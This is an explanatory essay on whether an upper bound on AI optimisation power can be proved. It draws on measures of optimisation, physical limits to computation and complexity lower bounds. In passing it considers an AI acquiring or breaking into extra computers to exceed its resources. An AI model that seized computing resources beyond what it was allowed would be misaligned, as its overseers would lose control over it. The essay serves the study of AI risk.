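# Can an Upper Bound on the Optimisation Power of AI Be Proved?

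## What would it mean to prove an upper bound on optimisation power?

Optimisation power measures how strongly a system pushes events towards the outcomes it prefers, compared with what would happen by default. A chess program has some optimisation power over a chessboard, and a government or large company has a great deal over much more of the world. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how much a future AI could have, and whether mathematics or physics sets a limit that no AI could exceed, however well designed.

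The question has become more pressing as AI companies have raised their aims. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. It then considers what might follow, up to superintelligence, an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. People already live alongside agents far more capable than any individual, such as ministries, armies and multinational corporations. These sometimes do great harm, and societies have built courts, elections and treaties to restrain them, with mixed success. If somebody proved that no AI could steer the world much more strongly than the largest human institutions do, AI would still add danger, but danger of a roughly familiar size. A bound a billion times higher would not give that reassurance.

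People hope for a proof about AI like the one physics has for perpetual-motion machines. Thermodynamics rules out all such machines, including those not yet designed, so a patent examiner can reject a new design without finding its specific flaw. An online essay, *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, looks in mathematics, the theory of computation and physics for an analogous argument that would rule out AI that keeps improving itself. It finds some limits. For instance, no known hardware can compute what is mathematically uncomputable, and a given volume of space can hold only so much computation. One reader replied that the essay argued fairly convincingly that limits exist, but gave no strong reason to think an AI would stop at any particular point. Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that an AI far beyond human level need not be omnipotent, so ruling out omnipotence would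 still leave room for such an AI.

Some of the more confident hopes for a low ceiling come from computer science. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the site of the investor Pebblebed, Keith Adams (2026) argues that "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas the difficulty of a computational problem does. Theorems about difficult problems are usually unwelcome to people who use computers, but Adams sees them as "invigorating AI safety results" when an AI has to solve the problems. Assessing that hope requires a definition of optimisation power precise enough to use in a theorem.

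### Counting in bits

Much of the later discussion starts from a definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. The definition requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst for the agent, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which in the simplest case just means counting them. In that case, Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. A smaller fraction means that the agent hit a narrower target. Because these fractions can be very small, Yudkowsky takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives the answer in bits. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit, so a fraction of 1/2 scores 1 bit, 1/4 scores 2 bits, and 1/1,024 scores 10 bits.

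A Rubik's cube is a convenient example because its positions are easy to count. The eight corner pieces can sit in 8! orders with 3⁷ combinations of twists, and the twelve edge pieces in 12! orders with 2¹¹ combinations of flips. Only half of the joint arrangements can be reached without taking the cube apart, which leaves 8! × 3⁷ × 12! × 2¹¹ ÷ 2 positions, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. Exactly one of them is the solved cube. An agent that aims for the solved cube and reaches it has achieved a 1 in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ outcome, which scores a little over 65 bits. Bits from unrelated tasks add up, so an agent that solves two cubes scores about 130.

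MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, restate the idea with probabilities in place of counts. Let P be the default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The optimisation power of achieving an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Two bits now means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four. The OP of an action with uncertain results is the average OP of its possible outcomes. The cube calculation is the special case in which every position is equally likely by default.

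This formula already implies a trivial upper bound. No agent can score more than −log₂ of the default probability of its favourite outcome, because nothing ranks above the favourite. For a single cube the bound is 65 bits, whether the agent is a ten-year-old or a superintelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) similarly observes that researchers have completely solved checkers, so no player can improve on the solution. These bounds are theorems, but they apply to very small worlds. The real world has vastly more possible outcomes, and the default probability of an agent's favourite may be too small for anyone to estimate.

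### What the bits leave out

The figure of 65 bits depends on choices that have nothing to do with the solver. It assumes a default in which every position is equally likely. Suppose instead that a child has just given a solved cube one turn, and that the default is one more random turn. A cube allows 18 different turns (six faces, each a quarter-turn either way or a half-turn), and only one of them undoes the child's. Restoring the cube then scores log₂ 18, or about 4 bits. If the child's sister was going to restore it anyway, the default probability of a solved cube is 1, and the same act scores 0 bits.

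Outside puzzles, the observer has to find a default distribution. One commenter on the post by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called this task "the entire problem, basically". In the commenter's example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score for getting one reflects the surroundings as much as the agent. The score also depends on the size of the outcome space. A program designed only to print the smallest number it can will print zero. That scores about 33 bits on a ten-digit display, where zero is one of 10¹⁰ outcomes, and about 66 bits on a twenty-digit display.

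The preference ordering matters just as much. An agent that wanted one particular scrambled position, and reached it, also scores 65 bits. An agent equally content with the solved cube and the 18 positions one turn away scores 61 bits for reaching any of them. An observer who does not know what the agent wants cannot compute either figure, and inferring the goal from the result is risky. Yudkowsky remarks that after thirty coin flips, it is hard to show that no mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Borrowing from data compression, he proposes accepting the hypothesis that a mind with certain goals is at work only if stating those goals, and the mind's power, shortens the total description of what happens.

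A ranking also records the order of outcomes but not the distances between them, which produces odd results when chance is involved. Take three outcomes, equally likely by default, that an agent values at 0, 3 and 4. A plan that secures the middle outcome is worth 3 to the agent and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth only 2, so the agent would choose the safe plan, yet the coin toss scores higher, at 0.79 bits on average. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried using the values themselves, but such values have no natural zero or unit, and a definition that changes when somebody multiplies every value by ten is suspect. Measuring everything from the worst outcome gets round this, but then anyone can push the score towards zero by adding an imaginary catastrophe to the list, even one with no chance of happening. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization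 Frame* (2024) adds that ranks at successive moments cannot sensibly be summed, which leaves only quantiles, such as the agent's worst moment, as summaries.

For safety, though, the serious problem is that bits don't measure stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the right setting takes one bit of optimisation, while solving a Rubik's Cube takes 65. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, makes the converse point that an AI need not be feared if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The effect of each bit depends on the problem. If half of all possible plans already achieve 99 per cent of what anyone could achieve, one bit is enough to reach that level, and a hundred more can add at most the last 1 per cent. A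 low upper bound in bits is therefore no reassurance until someone works out what an AI could do with that many.

Bits also don't measure how much computation a task takes. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared two tasks. In one, the agent gets two numbers and must find a third that, added to the first, gives the second. In the other, the agent gets a logical formula and must set each variable to true or false so that the formula comes out true. The tasks can be set up so that blind guessing succeeds equally often at both, and success then counts for the same number of bits. But the first task is just subtraction, while no known method solves the second quickly for every formula.

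An agent that searches blindly, trying k random possibilities and keeping the best, gets roughly log₂ k bits of optimisation, so a million tries yield about 20 bits. Solving a scrambled Rubik's Cube this way would take around 10¹⁹ tries, but practised people do it in under a minute because they know a method. A limit on computing steps therefore limits the bits of optimisation only where no method beats blind search.

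The measure counts only results, which is an advantage when comparing AIs with institutions. A ministry, for example, steers events with money, staff and legal authority as well as with clever people. An early commenter objected to Yudkowsky that the definition did not separate intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

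### Other quantities that go by similar names

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "optimization power" more broadly, to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That wording comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines a numerical measure of this ability. Its imaginary test puts an agent in every environment that a computer program could generate and takes a weighted average of the agent's scores. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler environments count for more. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) notes that the result always lies between zero and one, and that the highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run.

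The Legg–Hutter average rewards breadth. Hutter gives the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an agent that might be the best on Earth at one thing and can do nothing else. A ceiling on the average would therefore not tell us how well an AI might do at a single dangerous task. Legg and Hutter justify the weights in the average by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

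The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the effort that goes into improving a system. In his model, as the discussion guide *Superintelligence 6* sets it out, the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, which is how poorly the system responds to that effort. A thousand engineers working on an AI supply optimisation power in this sense. How strongly the finished AI then affects the world is a different quantity, and an upper bound would have to cover that quantity to be reassuring.

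Computing speed is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for all of these. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round down. This figure describes growth in resources, and inferring results from it takes a further argument. Commenting on MinibearRex's (2012) repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway asked whether an agent's score should be a rate, in bits per second, but objected that "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold."

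Hutter separates speed from intelligence with a thought experiment. Speeding up an agent and its whole environment together changes nothing in how they interact, but speeding up only the agent gives it longer to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. He suspects this gain has a limit too, since there may be only so much to extract from a limited amount of information.

### From lower bounds to upper bounds

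To prove an upper bound on optimisation power is to prove that no system of a given kind, with given resources, can exceed a given level on a given measure for a given set of tasks. The claim has no definite meaning unless all of these are specified.

Commenters under Armstrong's post argued at length about resources. One objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, gets the maximum score on Yudkowsky's measure even though it is a brainless procedure. Another replied that an AI would gain nothing from exhaustive search if someone were going to smash it in a year unless it produced something. The disagreement largely disappears if the score applies to a whole system, including the code, hardware and available power, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

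Whether there is an upper bound can depend just as much on the choice of measure. Hutter imagines a chess program whose strength, I, steadily approaches 1, the value for perfect play. If strength is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, it grows without bound, even though the program plays the same games. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but both are mathematically valid.

The game of twenty questions shows how a proof can limit every player without a theory of how players think. One person picks an object from an agreed list and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and an unlucky answer leaves the larger one, so k questions can reliably single out an object from at most 2ᵏ. A list of n objects therefore takes at least log₂ n questions, which is a lower bound on resources. The same result is an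 upper bound on players, because with twenty questions no person or future AI can be certain of success on a list longer than 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 objects.

Computer scientists look for statements of the same form about operations, the elementary steps of a computation. Suppose that every possible method for a task of size n takes at least T(n) operations on the hardest inputs. A machine that can perform only N operations must then fail on some inputs of every size for which T(n) exceeds N. The faster T grows, the tighter this limit is. If T(n) is 2ⁿ, a machine limited to 10²⁰ operations can handle all inputs only up to size 66 at best, and a million times as many operations raises that limit only to 86. Walsh (2016) uses this kind of arithmetic in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to argue that even exponential improvements in computers cannot overcome computational complexity. Some problems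 are undecidable, which means that no program, however fast, answers them correctly for every input.

This work often refers to two classes of problem, P and NP. P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Examples are sorting a list of names and finding the shortest route on a map. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any program can find one that quickly. (Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions.) Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, because checking a completed grid is quick. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that finding a solution is never drastically harder than checking one. A problem is NP-hard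 if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. One example is finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true.

Much of this theory concerns the worst case, the hardest inputs of a given size. Average-case difficulty, measured over inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, can be far lower. In twenty questions, a player who knows that the opponent picks "cat" half the time will ask about cats first and win half of all games with one question, however long the list of possible answers. Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that often do well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He adds that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers will fail on some classes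 of problem.

### The five premises of a reassuring proof

To get from limits on computation to a reassuring conclusion about AI, an argument needs five premises.

1. The AI can perform at most N operations. The number has to include every computer that the AI could buy, build or break into over the period in question, as well as the ones its makers gave it.

2. Certain tasks need more than N operations. This is the lower bound. It has to hold for every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has discovered, and for the inputs that the AI would actually meet.

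3. Gaining great power requires those tasks, and no easier substitute will do. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives an idea of what this premise has to exclude: an AI facing a hard general problem might exploit some regularity in the instance at hand, accept an approximate or merely probable solution, or find a way to avoid the problem altogether.

4. The mathematical model covers everything the agent can do. The theorem about twenty questions assumes that the player learns only from the answers, and it does not apply to someone who peeks at the card or bribes the opponent. A theorem about AI would likewise have to allow for experiments, for help from people and for machines of a kind that the model left out.

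5. The resulting ceiling lies near or below the level of human institutions. Without this premise the proof would establish only that AI has some limit, possibly far above anything people have had to deal with.

The comparison with institutions also requires a common scale. Premises 1 and 2 are stated in operations, which is not how people usually describe the strength of a government. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) starts with the electricity supply of a computing facility and uses the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, to cap the number of bits the facility can erase each second. To convert erasures into capability, it multiplies this cap by a constant, the most capability that an AI can gain from each erased bit. The cap follows from physics, but the constant is an assumption, and the final ceiling is proportional to it.

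The argument depends on all five premises. If any of them is false, the argument fails to prove that AI has a low ceiling, but it does not follow that the ceiling is high or that there is none.

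## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

The first premise of a reassuring proof needs a number N, the most operations that an AI could perform on all the computers it could get hold of. Physics offers several ways to find N, because a computer needs energy to change its state, space to store data and time to send signals, and established theories quantify these requirements. *The Singularity May Be Near* remarks that such limits "might represent an upper bound on optimization power", but adds that they may be too high to reach in practice.

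### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer that erases one bit of data must turn at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (A bit of data, which is a 0 or a 1, is different from a bit of optimisation.) At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

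*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains why erasing information produces heat. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its old value, some trace of that value must survive somewhere. If the trace is in another part of the memory, the computer has only moved the information. If it is in the random motion of molecules, their entropy has risen by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

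Ordinary logic gates such as AND erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate takes in 2 bits of information, outputs 0.81 and loses 1.19. A NOT gate loses nothing, because the input can be worked out from the output. Landauer's limit therefore sets no minimum energy for NOT. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation requires kT ln 2 of energy, but Lloyd points out that this was wrong.

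Laboratory tests agree with the theory. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory from a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two traps. They erased the bit by forcing the particle into one chosen trap, wherever it had started. Quick erasures gave off extra heat, but as they slowed the cycle, the average heat settled at the Landauer value. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result consistent with the limit for tiny magnets, which are more like the parts of a practical computer.

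The figure of kT ln 2 assumes that each of the memory's two states allows the same number of microscopic arrangements. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with a memory whose two states differed in this respect, in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of work on average. Resetting such a memory to the state with more arrangements takes less work, but writing fresh random data into it afterwards takes extra work, which cancels the saving over a full cycle.

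### Energy and speed

Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. A theorem of quantum mechanics sets another limit, which depends on how much energy the computer contains. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to get from one state to a distinct one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Two states are distinct if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

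The proof, as *Spacetime foam* (2008) sets it out, takes only a few lines. Quantum mechanics describes the system's state as a combination of energy levels Eₙ, with weights pₙ that add up to 1. The overlap between the state at time 0 and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ),

and the two states are distinct exactly when S(t) = 0. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

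Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, which rearranges to t ≥ πħ/2E.

In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit, usually stated as mc²/h bits a second for a computer of mass m, where h is 2πħ. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure. Bremermann's argument is less secure than the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle and of overlooking systems in which several states share the same energy.

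There is little hope of tightening the theorem in general, because some systems already change as fast as it allows. An older bound uses the spread of a system's energy, ΔE, instead of its average energy, E. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds and proved that a system can reach the combined bound exactly only if ΔE = E, and such systems exist. Lloyd gives the example of quantum computers that store a bit in the spin of an atomic nucleus. They flip their bits as fast as the theorem allows, and are slow only because the interaction that flips the bits has very little energy.

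The theorem limits a computer's speed by the energy it has available, not by the electricity it consumes. An operation requires energy but need not dissipate it, so in principle the computer can reuse the same energy for the next operation. The arrangement of the hardware doesn't change the limit. Dividing the energy equally among a thousand gates makes each one a thousand times slower, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

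### Storage and signals

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd calculates a much lower figure, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, by assuming that the whole kilogram turns into radiation and counting the states available to it. In theory, black holes reach Bekenstein's bound exactly, but claims about computing with them are less secure than the Margolus–Levitin theorem because physicists do not yet have a complete quantum theory of gravity.

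The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. In one tick of a 5-gigahertz clock, light travels 6 centimetres, which is not much more than the width of a large chip. A signal between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 0.07 seconds, or 70 million ticks of a one-gigahertz processor. An AI spread across the planet could do a lot of separate work in each place, but communication between distant parts would be slow compared with their processing speed.

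Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, singles out a 1988 result by Fisher as one of the few reasonably tight limits in the field. Fisher considers an unlimited number of fixed-size processors that send signals at a finite speed. In t steps a signal covers a distance proportional to t, so only processors within a volume proportional to t³ can influence an answer due after t steps. Each of them can complete at most t steps in that time, so together they can contribute about t⁴ steps. A job of T steps therefore takes at least about T^(1/4) steps of elapsed time, however many processors are used. For a job of 10²⁰ steps, the minimum is about 100,000. On a flat chip the exponent is 1/3, and the minimum rises to about 5 million. Fisher's result limits how soon an answer can arrive but does not limit the total number of operations.

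### Lloyd's kilogram and Lloyd's universe

Lloyd combined these limits to describe his "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying this energy by 2/πħ gives at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. With 2 × 10³¹ bits of memory in use, each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Light would take about 10¹⁰ times as long to cross the computer as an average bit takes to flip, so the computer would have to do nearly all its work in parallel.

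To reach that speed, the computer has to use all its mass as free energy for the computation. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of several hundred million degrees. His calculation assumes complete control over this plasma. The computer also has to expel its errors as heat, and Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, some 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, about as much as the Sun emits.

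He also considers a less extreme machine, in which the matter remains ordinary atoms. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, the machine could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This limit is ten orders of magnitude lower because most of the energy remains as mass and is unavailable for computation.

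*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applies the same reasoning to the region from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. In a universe of age t and density ρ, this region has a volume of about c³t³ and contains about ρc⁵t³ of energy. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a total of about ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. With a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years, the universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or on about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information. Lloyd drops small factors such as 2π, so only the exponents are meaningful. For comparison, he estimated that all the computers built by the time he wrote had performed no more than about 10³¹ operations.

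Markov objects to using such figures as a guide to engineering because they are "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". He says Lloyd's limits would let computing power keep doubling at its historical pace for about 150 years, while in 2014 the chip industry forecast only 10 to 20 more years of this growth. Manufacturing, wiring and cooling would limit computers long before quantum mechanics did.

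He is equally wary of limits that look tight. A standard formula in optics implies that a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers nevertheless kept using these lasers up to the 14-nanometre generation of chips, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The formula was correct, but it applied to a printing method they no longer used.

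### How firm is Landauer's limit?

Landauer's limit is the energy limit closest to everyday computing, since it concerns heat and electricity bills. It is also the only one with a known workaround. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the gate erases nothing because it keeps both of them.

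A reversible computer's memory fills up with intermediate results. The computer can clear them without erasing anything by copying the final answer and then running the computation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. In principle this gives off no heat per operation, however long the computation. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites an experiment in which moving electric charge without losing information gave off much less heat than kT ln 2.

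A reversible computer still produces heat when it corrects errors, because it has to erase the record of each one, releasing at least kT ln 2 per bit. Its heat then depends on how often it makes errors, which engineers can reduce, rather than on how many operations it performs. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* caps an AI's capability at a facility's maximum rate of erasure multiplied by a constant. But if better machines can do ever more computation for each bit they erase, Landauer's principle does not stop that constant from rising.

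Reversible hardware is difficult to build. In conventional chips a bit is a quantity of electric charge, and a circuit can recover the energy of that charge only if it keeps track of the bit's value. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing reversible circuits, explains that losing a bit therefore dissipates the full switching energy, far more than the Landauer minimum. Recovering the energy requires extra lines, storage for leftover outputs and time to undo each computation. The circuit also has to change its voltages gradually, so halving the energy lost roughly halves the speed. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that a reversible version of an existing chip would also take up more area.

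Vaire, a London start-up, has gone further than most. Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim, then unverified by outsiders, that early tests of its components pointed to halving the electricity needed for many computations. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Vaire's complete test chip, Ice River, later used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Its designers concentrated on the power supply and, as the company's technology chief told eeNews Europe, deliberately kept the logic simple, so we can infer little from the result about a processor that could run an AI. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University who was not involved in the project, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Slow chips that run cool can be packed closer together to make up for their speed, but buying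 the extra chips adds to the cost.

Markov had already questioned how much energy reversible logic could save. Conventional chips at the time lost 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. A wire's output matches its input, so it erases no information, but it still wastes energy. Changing only the logic gates would therefore not reduce that loss.

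Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The minimum for the erasure itself, kT ln 2, falls with temperature, and at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, it is 71 times lower than at 300 kelvin. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a warm room. Each joule of heat therefore uses about 71 joules in all, which exactly cancels the saving. Cooling reduces the total only where the surroundings are already cold. Deep space, at about 3 kelvin, would allow around a hundred times as many erasures per joule as a warm room.

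*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes a device that stores a bit in the position of a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. In its numerical analysis, erasing the bit at 4.2 kelvin takes energy within a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, but the experiment used a steady oscillating force and did not erase the bit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the figure at about five times the limit, and adds that the energy used for refrigeration considerably reduces a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

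The Margolus–Levitin theorem is a result about quantum systems, so its limit on operations applies to quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. On some problems, though, a quantum computer can accomplish more with the same number of operations. In theory, it can factor a large number in polynomial time, which no known method does on an ordinary computer, but it offers no such gain for sorting a list. The same limit on operations may therefore allow the two kinds of machine to do quite different things.

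### What a data centre could do

For realistic budgets, the useful quantity is FLOP, or arithmetic operations, per joule of electricity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, derives a ceiling from Landauer's limit. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

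The figure of 10 erasures is the weakest step. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of gates, many of which erase information. A circuit that made only 10 erasures would have to undo most of its intermediate steps, so it would already be largely reversible. A fully reversible chip could exceed 3 × 10¹⁹, as Forethought acknowledges, so the number is a sensible benchmark for efficient hardware but not a proven limit on all hardware. Forethought also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the current approach to chipmaking has room for only about a 200-fold improvement.

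A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses 10⁹ joules a second. If all of that energy reached the chips and they ran at full capacity, the data centre could perform 10²² FLOP a second today, 2 × 10²⁴ after Epoch's 200-fold improvement, and 3 × 10²⁸ at Forethought's ceiling. A real data centre would perform less in each case, because cooling also uses power and the chips are sometimes idle while they wait for data.

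The number of data centres can grow too. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity at the time of its estimate, and that their share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would allow the energy used by AI chips to grow by a factor of about 300,000, or 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add roughly 9 more. These figures exclude gains from better software, which Forethought estimates separately.

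At the rates that Genewein and colleagues give for better hardware and higher spending, computing capacity would grow 3.75-fold a year. Growth at that pace would use up Forethought's total of 11 orders of magnitude for chips and energy on Earth in about 19 years. Those rates are unlikely to last that long, because spending that grew 2.5-fold a year for two decades would outgrow the world economy. Money and construction will probably slow growth well before Landauer's limit does.

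The following table extends the arithmetic to a full year of running and treats one FLOP as one operation.

| Computer | Operations per second | Operations in a year | Base-two logarithm of the yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre today | 10²² | 3 × 10²⁹ | 98 |
| The same, with chips 200 times as efficient | 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10³¹ | 106 |
| The same, at Forethought's ceiling | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ | 120 |
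| The Sun's whole output, at the same ceiling | 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁵³ | 178 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |

So premise 1 is true for some N, but choosing N involves a trade-off. The figures from physics alone, such as Lloyd's, are enormous. The smaller ones depend on today's chips, power stations and budgets, which a capable AI might help to change. An argument that uses the top row therefore needs a further reason to think the AI's computation would stay within that row's figure.

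How much this matters depends on the task. If a task of size n needs 2ⁿ operations, the last column gives the largest size that each computer could handle in a year. That size rises only from 98 with one data centre to 178 with the whole output of the Sun, and even Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the entire universe would raise it only to about 399. Even a very generous N therefore gives a useful limit for such a task. If the task needs only n³ operations, however, going from the data centre to the Sun multiplies the manageable size by about 100 million, and a ceiling on operations rules out very little.

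These limits apply regardless of what the operations achieve. The last column gives the bits of optimisation that each computer could get from blind search, at one random try per operation. A blind search that used every operation in the history of the universe would get about 399 bits. A practised person can get 456 bits in a few minutes by solving seven scrambled Rubik's Cubes one after another.

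## Which problems are provably hard, and which are only believed to be?

A ceiling on an AI's operations is useful only with the second premise, that certain tasks need more operations than the ceiling allows. Mathematicians have proved such lower bounds for some problems, but they have only conjectures for most of the problems that people cite in arguments about AI. In October 2026, two AI companies announced that their models had refuted one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

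### Problems with a proof of hardness

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which says that a computer with substantially more time can solve problems that it could not solve with less. The proof constructs such a problem, whose input is the text of a program, n characters long. The correct answer depends on what that program does when it is run on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If it outputs yes or no, the correct answer is the opposite. If it does not finish, the correct answer is no.

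Suppose somebody claims that a program, Q, solves this problem in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. If we run Q on its own text, it finishes in time, so the correct answer is the opposite of whatever Q answers, and Q is wrong on this input. (If Q is fast only on long inputs, we can lengthen its text with comments that do nothing.) The argument doesn't depend on how Q works, so it covers every program, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A slower program can solve the problem by carrying out the run, which takes a little more than 2ⁿ steps.

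The constructed problem is artificial, but mathematicians have used the theorem to prove that some more familiar problems are hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess on an n × n board, where the task is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. They showed how to translate any input to a problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position, on a board whose size is polynomial in the length of the input. A polynomial-time method for chess would therefore solve all of those problems in polynomial time, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. The result depends on letting n grow without limit. It gives no minimum time for ordinary chess, because ordinary chess has a finite number of positions and a program could in principle look up each answer in a table.

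Other unconditional results concern only how many times an algorithm must consult its input. For example, if at most one of N closed boxes holds a prize, an ordinary computer may have to open all of them to find it. A quantum computer can in effect open many boxes at once, giving each a certain weight, and Lov Grover showed in 1996 that about 0.8√N openings are enough. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better.

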